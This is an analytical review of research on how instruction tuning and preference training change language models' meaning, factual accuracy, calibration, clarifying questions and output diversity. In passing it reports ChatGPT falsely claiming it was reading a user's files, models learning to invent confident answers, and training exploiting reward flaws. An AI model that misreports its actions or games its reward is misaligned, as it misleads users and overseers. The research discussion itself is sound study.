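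Comparisons seem to have one advantage over demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model's own replies succeed or fail, which is closer to the way evolution favours a heart for what it does. With demonstrations, the model learns to predict a contractor's reply, even when that reply is mistaken. But reinforcement learning also rewards replies that raters prefer by mistake. DPO, which Coelho Mollo and Millière use in their example, can train a model on stored replies that other models wrote. If the model's own successes and failures were essential, DPO on such data wouldn't meet the condition.

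If demonstrations are enough to connect a model's words to the world, some pretraining text seems to be enough too. Encyclopaedia editors also try to get the facts right, and developers select pretraining text partly for its quality, so a model that learns to predict an encyclopaedia entry is learning from text that people wrote and chose for its accuracy. Many base models also go through mid-training on questions with answers. Demonstrations focus more on accurate replies than ordinary pretraining text does, but this looks like a difference of degree. Human feedback would then strengthen a standard of accuracy that was already present for some subjects.

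### Rival accounts of reference

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reach a similar conclusion about base models by a different route in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They draw on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's idea that what a word refers to depends on its history in a community rather than on what each speaker knows. In Kripke's example, many people know the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had discovered first. They still refer to Peano when they say "Peano", because they got the name from others who used it for him.

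The text used to train a model has a history of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model has had no other contact with the world. A base model's "Canberra" would then already refer to Canberra. Tuning would add little to the reference of ordinary words, although it could introduce new names, such as "Pangolin" for the German-speaking assistant. It might also affect the reference of "I", because a base model writes "I" on behalf of one author after another, while a tuned model usually writes it as the same assistant.

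The main doubt about this account is whether a language model belongs to the community in the relevant sense. A parrot that repeats "Peano" also got the name from people, but few of us would say it was talking about a mathematician. People who pick up a name normally intend to use it as others do, and it is unclear whether a model has this intention or needs it.

Stone and Stojnić avoid the problem by separating what a sentence means from what its producer means by it. They hold that if a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence is true and has its usual English meaning, whether or not Claude means anything by it. In their account, social conventions and the mechanical side of language production give the sentence this meaning, as they do when a person misspeaks. They call meaning "a low bar" that requires no mind, intention or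 understanding.

According to this account, tuning affects which meaningful sentences a chatbot produces but does not make them meaningful. The way raters work supports this, because a rater has to read "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as a sentence about Canberra before marking it as true. Stone and Stojnić point out that judging a chatbot's honesty assumes that its output can be true or false. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the rater supplies an interpretation at first, but that training on many such judgements gives the model's internal states functions of their own. Both accounts could be right, because one is about the sentences and the other is about the states that produce them.

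Stone and Stojnić also explain why it matters that the false replies to Guinzburg were meaningful. ChatGPT's reply "I am actually reading them" misled her because it had its ordinary meaning. Meaningless words would not have made any claim about what ChatGPT was doing, so they could not have made a false one.

Opponents of this view hold that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* starts from the fact that one expression can have several meanings. "He went to the bank" may be about money or a river, and the speaker's intention settles which. The paper extends this to all expressions and argues that language models lack the necessary intentions, partly because they learn only from text. On this account, human feedback would make a model's outputs meaningful only if it gave the model those intentions. A character in a novel has intentions without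 anyone actually holding them, and the same may be true of the Assistant if tuning selects a character, as the persona selection model holds.

Bender and Koller likewise define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate, and argue that no system can learn this relation from form alone. But they allow that a system might learn it from text combined with data that connects the text to something else. Ratings are data of another kind, but a poor source of meanings, since a choice between two replies provides at most one bit of information. Coelho Mollo and Millière need less from ratings, because in their argument the model has already picked up its information about Canberra from text, and the ratings only give it a standard of correctness.

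Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, argued in 2020 that there was no good reason to rule out understanding in models trained by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of their data from other parts. The data can include more than prose, such as unit tests, and a model could learn to connect "cold" to low temperatures from text recorded alongside temperature readings. If Potts is right, human feedback is one way to connect words to the world, but a base model could make the connection without it. How much tuning adds would then depend on what the pretraining data contained.

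Rhee (2026) takes a position between these extremes, arguing that a model's words refer, but only in a limited way and through language. On this view, tuning could correct what a model says about Canberra and make it more reliable, but the model's only contact with the city would still be through what people have written or said about it.

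## Whether tuning makes a model say what it knows

A user who asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia wants the right city or, failing that, an admission that the model doesn't know. A base model has learned many facts from its training text, and tuning could make its answers match those facts more closely. Tuning could also teach the model to answer every question confidently, even when it doesn't know the answer.

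### Demonstrations and missing facts

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that demonstrations alone can teach a model to make things up. The AI news site The Decoder reported his examples. One training question asks for the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that learned this in pretraining practices stating a fact it knows. Another question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, which is *Solo*. If the model never learned that title, the example can teach it to guess a plausible title, even though the answer given is correct.

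Training can also cause the opposite fault, teaching a model to hold back what it knows, if a contractor writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered. Goldberg (2023), in an essay explaining Schulman's argument, expects both faults when developers tune one model on another's replies, as Gudibande and colleagues did with ChatGPT's. The tuned model would learn to answer questions even when it lacks a fact that ChatGPT had, and to abstain when it has the fact but ChatGPT did not.

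People who write demonstrations can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has. Reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty by scoring the model's own answers. Suppose a model recalls the titles of famous films and invents those of obscure ones. The invented titles are usually wrong and score lower, so training teaches the model to use any signal in the network that distinguishes recalling from inventing. This works only if the network already contains such a signal, and Schulman thinks it does, at least for simple questions.

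Goldberg concludes that developers must use reinforcement learning to get truthful answers from a model's own knowledge. That conclusion is too strong, because the argument applies only to demonstrations written without regard to what the model knows. Reinforcement learning also depends on demonstrations here, as Goldberg accepts, because a model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it.

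Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) made a more general version of the argument. Someone good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model that imitates this person will rarely use one either, even if its own arithmetic is poor, and its output will give the user no warning. Gao also expected training with rewards to correct this fault, but warned that a model may exploit flaws in the reward. The usual KL penalty doesn't help much, because it penalizes a useful change in confidence as much as any other change.

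### Tuning on facts the model didn't have

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about missing facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first had to find out which facts a model already contained. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and questions built from the Wikidata database. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each containing four other questions of the same kind with their answers. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which made 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

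| Category | Rule | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but some samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
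| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers then tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. A copy usually did best on new questions after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes the copies could reproduce all the examples, and those with more unknown facts in their data had become worse at answering new questions.

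A simple formula fits these results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the whole tuning set, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In one such run, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The formula also fitted questions about relations absent from the tuning data, with smaller coefficients of 3.2 for K and −3.0 for U. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model worse at answering questions about who founded something.

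Gekhman and colleagues also tuned copies on facts from a single category. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers at the best stopping point, then after 50 passes.

| Tuning data | All test questions | Highly known facts | Maybe known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
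| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |

Tuning on facts that the model produced only with some prompts made it better at producing other facts of that kind. Tuning on facts that it always got right did not give the best result. All four sets had the same question-and-answer format, so format can't explain the difference in results. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that most knowledge comes from pretraining, as LIMA claims, but that tuning teaches more than style or format.

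The last row is harder to explain. After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model missed over 40% of the questions it had answered correctly with every prompt before tuning. A habit of guessing when unsure shouldn't affect those questions much. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to answer without relying on what it knows. Another possible cause, cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. These answers could displace facts the model still has.

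Gekhman and colleagues took a tuning set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and changed the answers for that half to "I don't know". A copy of the model tuned on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and its accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall with longer training. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the copy tuned on the original answers. So demonstrations can teach a model to abstain fairly selectively if the people writing them know which facts the model knows. Sorting the dataset into known and unknown facts took more than 15 million model answers.

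The new copy also lost about seven right answers in every hundred. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, and others may have been facts it knew but no longer stated. The experiment can't separate the two, and it didn't test the second half of Schulman's argument, in which the demonstrations leave out facts that the model knows. All these results come from one model and short answers.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

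Even a model with a reliable signal of what it knows may have little incentive to use it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace errors about facts such as birthdays to pretraining. No pattern connects a person's name to a birthday, so a model can only memorise it. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Tuning could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know a birthday, but the researchers argue that the tests developers use discourage this.

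Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the guess is worth 0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" is worth zero. Even a random date, with one chance in 365, is worth more than abstaining. If a wrong answer costs a point, the guess is worth

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

and abstaining is better. With this penalty, a guess pays only if it is more likely right than wrong. To set the threshold at any other confidence t, the test can deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9.

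Which of Gekhman's two copies of the model scores higher depends on whether errors are penalized. Without a penalty, the copy that always answered scores 43 out of 100 and the one that sometimes abstained scores 36. With one point off for each error, they score −14 and +14. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy alone would pick the copy that always answered.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but a fair answer with an invented fact may still score higher than "I don't know" under its grading guidelines. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of existing benchmarks, so a model can adjust to it.

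Their evidence concerns incentives, and they did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether the rate of invented answers changed. In many cases, benchmarks influence training only indirectly, through developers' choices. The incentive is more direct in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, where a model often earns one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise.

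Comparisons between replies don't settle the matter either. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a right answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. If these rewards are R, A and W, a guess pays when its chance of being right exceeds

(A − W) / (R − W)

If a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, it maximizes its expected reward by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the reward for a wrong answer is −9 instead, the threshold rises to 90%, although the ranking of the three outcomes is the same. Schulman raised this problem in his lecture, saying that a reward model trained on rankings doesn't indicate how much better one answer is than another. The Bradley-Terry model does infer distances between rewards, but it bases them on how consistently people prefer one reply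 to another, which may have little to do with how much harm an error does.

### Confidence before and after tuning

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% should be correct. The pretraining loss encourages calibration, because a model that is systematically overconfident or underconfident could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

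Kalai and colleagues reprint calibration charts that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards.

Training a model to give right answers can make its probabilities overstate how likely those answers are to be right, without removing any knowledge. Suppose a calibrated model answers a group of two-option questions, giving one option 70% and the other 30% each time. If it samples its answers in those proportions, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always picks the likelier option, it is right 70% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the probability of that option towards 100%, though it is still right in only 70% of cases.

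Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in six newer open models. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Their calibration error groups answers into ten bands B by confidence and averages the gap in each band:

ECE = Σ (|B|/N) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

N is the number of answers, so larger bands count for more. They tested each tuned model with the chat template and with the base model's plain prompt, to separate the effect of tuning from that of the template. The table gives rounded percentages.

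| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with template | Error, base | Error, tuned, plain prompt | Error, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 → 69 | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74 → 79 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68 → 73 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81 → 83 | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49 → 58 | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73 → 74 | 10 | 22 | 25 |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. Most of the loss in calibration appeared with the plain prompt, so the chat template isn't the main cause. The loss ranged from about 5 points for the larger Llama to 36 for the smaller Gemma, which suggests that it depends on how developers tune a model.

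Other work links poor calibration to several stages of tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite one finding that reward models tend to score confident replies higher whether or not they are correct, and another that instruction tuning and synthetic data harm calibration. *BaseCal* (2026) attributes overconfidence to both instruction tuning and RLHF. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat model's answers depended more on how a question was worded, so its confidence under one wording may be a poor guide to how it answers under another.

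Users normally see a model's words, not the probabilities behind them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models to state, as a percentage, how likely an answer was to be correct. The tuned models again did worse than the base models, but the base models' errors were already between 17% and 52%. A base model's probabilities can therefore be well calibrated while its stated confidence is unreliable, even before tuning.

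The models' stated confidence also depended on who seemed to have given the answer. The researchers showed tuned models identical answers, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on the measure used. If the models were being sycophantic, we would expect them to be more confident in the user's answers. Moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking about it improved calibration without any retraining.

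Worse calibration doesn't always mean less honest answers. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can avoid the errors of pretraining only by departing from the probabilities that pretraining favours, as a model does when it answers "I don't know" to every birthday it hasn't memorised. But the models in the table had to choose among four options, so such caution can't explain their higher calibration errors. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that tuning will keep harming calibration as long as developers judge models by accuracy alone.

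### Stored facts and the truth direction

If tuning erased facts or changed where the model stored them, overconfidence could be a side effect. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues looked for such changes in two families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Researchers gave a model pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. While the model processed the false statement, they replaced the activations at one point in the network with those from the true statement. If the answer moved towards "TRUE", that point carried information about the fact. Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map of where the model uses the fact. The maps for the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B were nearly the same, with correlations of at least 0.98.

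The researchers then moved activations between the two models. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned one, but the reverse transfer often failed. Tuning had apparently kept the old way of representing facts and added new ways.

Du and colleagues also calculated a direction for truth from true and false statements, using the same method as for persona vectors. A classifier built from the base model's direction sorted true from false statements in the tuned Llama with 81% to 99% accuracy, depending on the subject, compared with 82% to 99% for one built from the tuned model's own direction. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction changed the tuned model's verdicts about as effectively as adding or subtracting the tuned model's own.

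By contrast, tuning had changed the direction for refusing harmful requests. Removing the tuned Llama's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. Refusing a request that the model could carry out but shouldn't is different from admitting ignorance.

To study confidence, the researchers examined entropy neurons, which make a model's probabilities more or less concentrated without changing their order. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, so these neurons don't explain the loss of calibration. The cause inside the network remains unknown.

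These results count against the idea that tuning makes models overconfident by destroying their knowledge, but they don't show that a tuned model can recognize when it lacks a fact. The statements were simple and mostly about well-documented things, and judging a finished sentence is easier than deciding whether to answer an open question. A model could reliably distinguish true statements from false ones about Paris but be unable to do so for Benedict in Hubbard County.

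### What the four views predict

Gekhman's tuning sets had the same layout but different effects depending on which facts they contained, which should not have happened if tuning taught only format. The superficial alignment hypothesis is better supported in its claim that facts come from pretraining. The models learned new facts slowly during tuning, and Du and colleagues found old facts where pretraining had left them. The hypothesis's supporters could also count confidence as style, which would fit the higher accuracy and worse calibration of tuned models, but this style determines whether a model invents a date or admits that it doesn't know.

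According to the persona selection model, a demonstration containing a fact the network hasn't learned is evidence that the Assistant knows more than the network does. The network can play such a character only by inventing answers. We would therefore expect invention to spread to unrelated subjects and confidence to depend on which character gave the answer, and both happened. But a well-informed character should still know who founded Science of Mind, so this view doesn't explain why the network lost facts it had learned well.

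The six newer models gave more correct answers, as expected if tuning adds abilities. But in Gekhman's experiment, well-chosen data helped most with facts that the base model could already produce with some prompts, so elicitation of existing knowledge explains the gain equally well. Declining to answer when unsure is a better candidate for a new ability, because the base model's probabilities may indicate doubt but its replies rarely express it.

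Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument suggests that feedback about truth should make a model's answers depend more on internal states that carry facts. Du and colleagues found a truth direction in the model before it had received any feedback, so tuning didn't create that direction. They did not test whether feedback made the model's open-ended answers rely on it more. InstructGPT's lower rate of invented content isn't evidence that it did, because that rate was measured on tasks that supplied the text to draw on.

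A more decisive experiment would start from a base model without instructions in its pretraining data and sort facts into known and unknown by Gekhman's method. Researchers would tune four copies of the model on questions in the same format. Two copies would learn the right answers, one to known questions and one to unknown questions. The other two would learn to reply "I don't know", with the same split. Each copy would then go through reinforcement learning twice, once with a penalty for errors and once without. Researchers would test the results on unrelated subjects and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

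If the copy that learned to abstain on questions it could answer also withheld facts on other subjects, the untested half of Schulman's argument would be right. If the penalty alone made every copy abstain where it lacked the fact, scoring a model's own answers would matter more than the choice of demonstrations. The researchers could also prompt the copies with solved examples to see whether missing facts returned. If they did, that would suggest tuning had changed the model's format or character, rather than overwriting the facts, as it might have if no prompt could recover them.

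## Whether tuning improves or narrows conversation

Sometimes an assistant lacks information that only the user can supply, such as what a word in the request means. People in that position usually ask. In one online English lesson, a student said that being the leader of the class was like being "the president or mayor", and the teacher asked whether that meant a head girl. ChatGPT, continuing the same conversation, didn't ask what the student meant and replied that this was great to hear and that leading a class was a big responsibility.

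The teacher's question is an example of communicative grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three kinds of grounding act. A clarification checks the meaning of something already said, as the teacher's question did. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", shows that the listener has understood. A follow-up asks for more information, as when a supporter hears about someone's new job and asks whether they are happy about it. Putting "OK" in front of a question helps distinguish a follow-up from a clarification. "OK, are you happy about it?" sounds natural, but "OK, do you mean a head girl?" sounds odd, so the second question is probably a clarification.

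### Counting the questions

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the human conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 labelled the acts in both the human and GPT-3.5 messages, and its labels mostly matched the researchers' own. Each cell gives the percentage of messages with that act, first for people and then for GPT-3.5.

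| Conversations | Follow-up | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9, 10.8 | 12.9, 1.1 | 3.1, 0 |
| Teaching | 12.0, 11.6 | 16.6, 5.7 | 3.8, 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2, 1.7 | 6.1, 1.8 | 0.3, 0 |

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts. The count may exaggerate the gap in acknowledgements, because it included only messages that contained nothing else. A message that began with "I understand" and continued with three paragraphs of advice would not be counted as an acknowledgement.

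A model could also ask plenty of questions at the wrong moments. The researchers therefore measured whether the model and the person used an act at the same points, with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters because most messages contain no follow-up. At the rates in the first row, a person and a model that placed their follow-ups at random would agree on about 67% of turns. In the emotional-support conversations, kappa for follow-ups was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When people judged what to say in these conversations, agreement between them averaged only about 0.38 across the three acts, so there is often no single right moment to ask.

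### What training on preferences changed

To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B first on demonstrations and then with DPO, and tested ten versions from each stage on the emotional-support conversations. Agreement with people showed no trend during training on demonstrations but fell for all three acts during DPO.

Preference training had a mixed effect on how often the model used these acts. Follow-ups fell from 20% of messages to 16%, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%, and clarifications stayed below 1%. In this experiment, the training mainly made the model worse at choosing when to use the acts. In a second set of models, which other researchers had tuned on human feedback, both frequency and kappa fell. With DPO, the acts became 12% less frequent on average and kappa dropped by 42.5%.

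The preference data offer a likely explanation. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset used for Mistral, 18.4% of the rejected replies contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that people who judge a single reply tend to favour one that deals with the request immediately. The benefit of a question comes after the user has answered it, in a part of the conversation that the rater does not see.

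Suppose a request has two possible meanings and a model's best guess is right 60% of the time. If only the next reply earns a reward, answering is worth 0.6 on average and asking is worth nothing. Over a whole conversation, both routes can lead to the right answer. Asking costs the user some effort c, while a wrong guess costs d to correct, so asking is better when

c < 0.4 × d

When a request is clear and the guess is wrong perhaps 2% of the time, the right-hand side shrinks to 0.02 × d, and a clarifying question is probably just a nuisance. A good assistant therefore has to judge how uncertain it is and know how to phrase a question.

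Instructing a model to ask questions doesn't easily teach it when to ask them. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, follow-ups rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%. Its agreement with humans on when to follow up, measured by kappa, doubled to 0.26, which seems a larger gain than the researchers acknowledge. But the model asked few clarifying questions, and it asked them at the wrong points slightly more often than chance would predict.

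### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward instead. For each possible reply, they had GPT-4o-mini play a user with a particular goal and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward was the average score of the conversations that followed from it:

score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The middle term penalizes how much the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Another language model rates the interactivity. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation.

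In one case, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, immediately wrote code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The retrained model first asked about such choices, and its final program passed every test. A language model that scored only the helpfulness of the first reply rated the immediate code higher.

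The table compares the starting model, the same model with a prompt encouraging questions, and the version retrained with DPO on these rewards. All three worked with simulated users.

| Test | Starting model | With prompt | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
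| Interactivity when editing documents (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The last row is the weakest evidence, since training rewarded interactivity directly. Stronger evidence comes from a study in which 201 people wrote documents with one of the three assistants. Those who used the retrained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the starting model. Some still complained that the retrained model asked for information they had already given.

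The retrained model also learned to ask too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. If one question in ten were ambiguous, it would ask roughly 5 useful clarifying questions and 25 needless ones per hundred, compared with roughly 2 and 9 before retraining. Rewarding later turns can reverse the decline in questions, but this model had not learned to ask selectively.

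### Fewer kinds of answer

Conversation can also narrow because a model keeps giving the same answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, reports that models trained with human feedback handle new prompts well but concentrate their probability on fewer replies. Robert Kirk and colleagues had already studied both effects in a paper that is often cited for the loss of variety.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions of it. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and repeated the request until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight excess of 7s. Tuning made that excess much larger, and Meta's tuned version answered 7 most of the time.

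The models then played games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. The opponent could see the probability of each of the model's moves and chose the best response to the most likely one. The scores are for models with 70 billion parameters and show the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
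| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after demonstrations | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Training on demonstrations accounts for more than half of Tülu's decline at hide and seek, so preference training isn't the only cause of the narrowing. The last stage, reinforcement learning, made little further difference.

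West and Potts held four small contests, each with 15 four-line poems on a subject such as coffee. In every contest, people rated a poem by the base model the most original, including one that begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", but they never rated one of its poems the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Four contests can't establish a general rule, but if raters elsewhere have similar tastes, training on their choices would favour pleasant poems, such as the one by Tülu that begins "Rich aroma fills the air".

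Less variety can be an improvement, because a base model's range includes wrong answers and text that ignores the request, and tuning is supposed to make those rarer. It is a concern when a request has many good answers.

### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied such requests using 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations. They collected 50 replies per prompt from each model, converted each reply into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the vectors were. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

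These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that replies to unrelated prompts score about 0.1 to 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they sorted the ideas, 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The figure for all pairs was 61% in one of Jiang's experiments, so the models do repeat themselves, though less than the raw scores suggest.

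When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies mentioned a river. People have used that comparison since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often they would choose it today. The researchers ran a small pilot with crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity comes from pretraining data, tuning, or models learning from one another's output. Their data suggest one way tuning could contribute. They had 25 people rate each reply and found that reward models matched the average rating less well when replies were similar in quality. A reward model might score one of two equally popular metaphors slightly higher for no good reason. If the KL penalty is weak, reinforcement learning can turn that small difference into a strong preference, as it can with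 flattery, so that the model almost never uses the other metaphor.

### Predicting what people do

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, including their mistakes. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep this skill after tuning. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants pressed E if a word existed and R if it didn't, and one person mistakenly pressed R for "seaplane".

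The researchers used the pretraining loss to measure how well each model fit the participants' responses, counting only those responses. They compared each base model with its tuned versions by dividing the difference in average loss by the spread of the losses, which gives an effect size called Cohen's d.

Tuned models predicted people less well in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training on reasoning and 0.07 for adding vision. These effects are all below 0.2, which is itself conventionally considered small, so the result is notable mainly for its consistency. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning.

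The gap also grew with each generation of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, which may account for some of the widening. Binz and colleagues attribute the widening to developments in post-training.

Binz and colleagues conclude that overconfidence may be one reason tuned models predict people's choices less well, but can't be the only one. An overconfident model gives its likeliest answer too high a probability. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 1.39, although both rank A first. If tuning only made models overconfident, their likeliest answer would match people's choices as often as before. In experiments with a fixed set of options, it matched them less often.

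Researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning. This is an improvement for someone who wants help with a logic problem, but a drawback for a researcher who uses a chatbot to stand in for survey participants. Adding participant details such as age, nationality and diagnosis to the prompt made little difference, changing the fit to human responses by at most 0.02 in either direction for both base and tuned models.

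Further training can also improve the fit to human responses. Centaur, a model tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the collection, predicted people better in experiments it hadn't trained on, with an average effect of 0.28. Whether tuning improves the fit evidently depends on what it rewards.

### Whether prompting brings the variety back

If tuning only hides a model's range, the right prompt should reveal it. In Verbalized Sampling, a method from 2025, the user prompts the model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program then draws one from the list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee, and attributes the lost variety to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text.

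The stated probabilities may not be the useful part of Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all possible answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92% and 89%. Both tuned models could still produce most of the answers when asked for a list.

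However, asking for a list doesn't restore the original probabilities. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once, the tuned models used all the numbers much more evenly, but their most common kind of list had no repeats, which happens by chance only about once in 650 lists. The base model repeated numbers about as often as a random process would. The tuned models produced variety by avoiding numbers they had already written. A user who asked for one number would still probably get 7.

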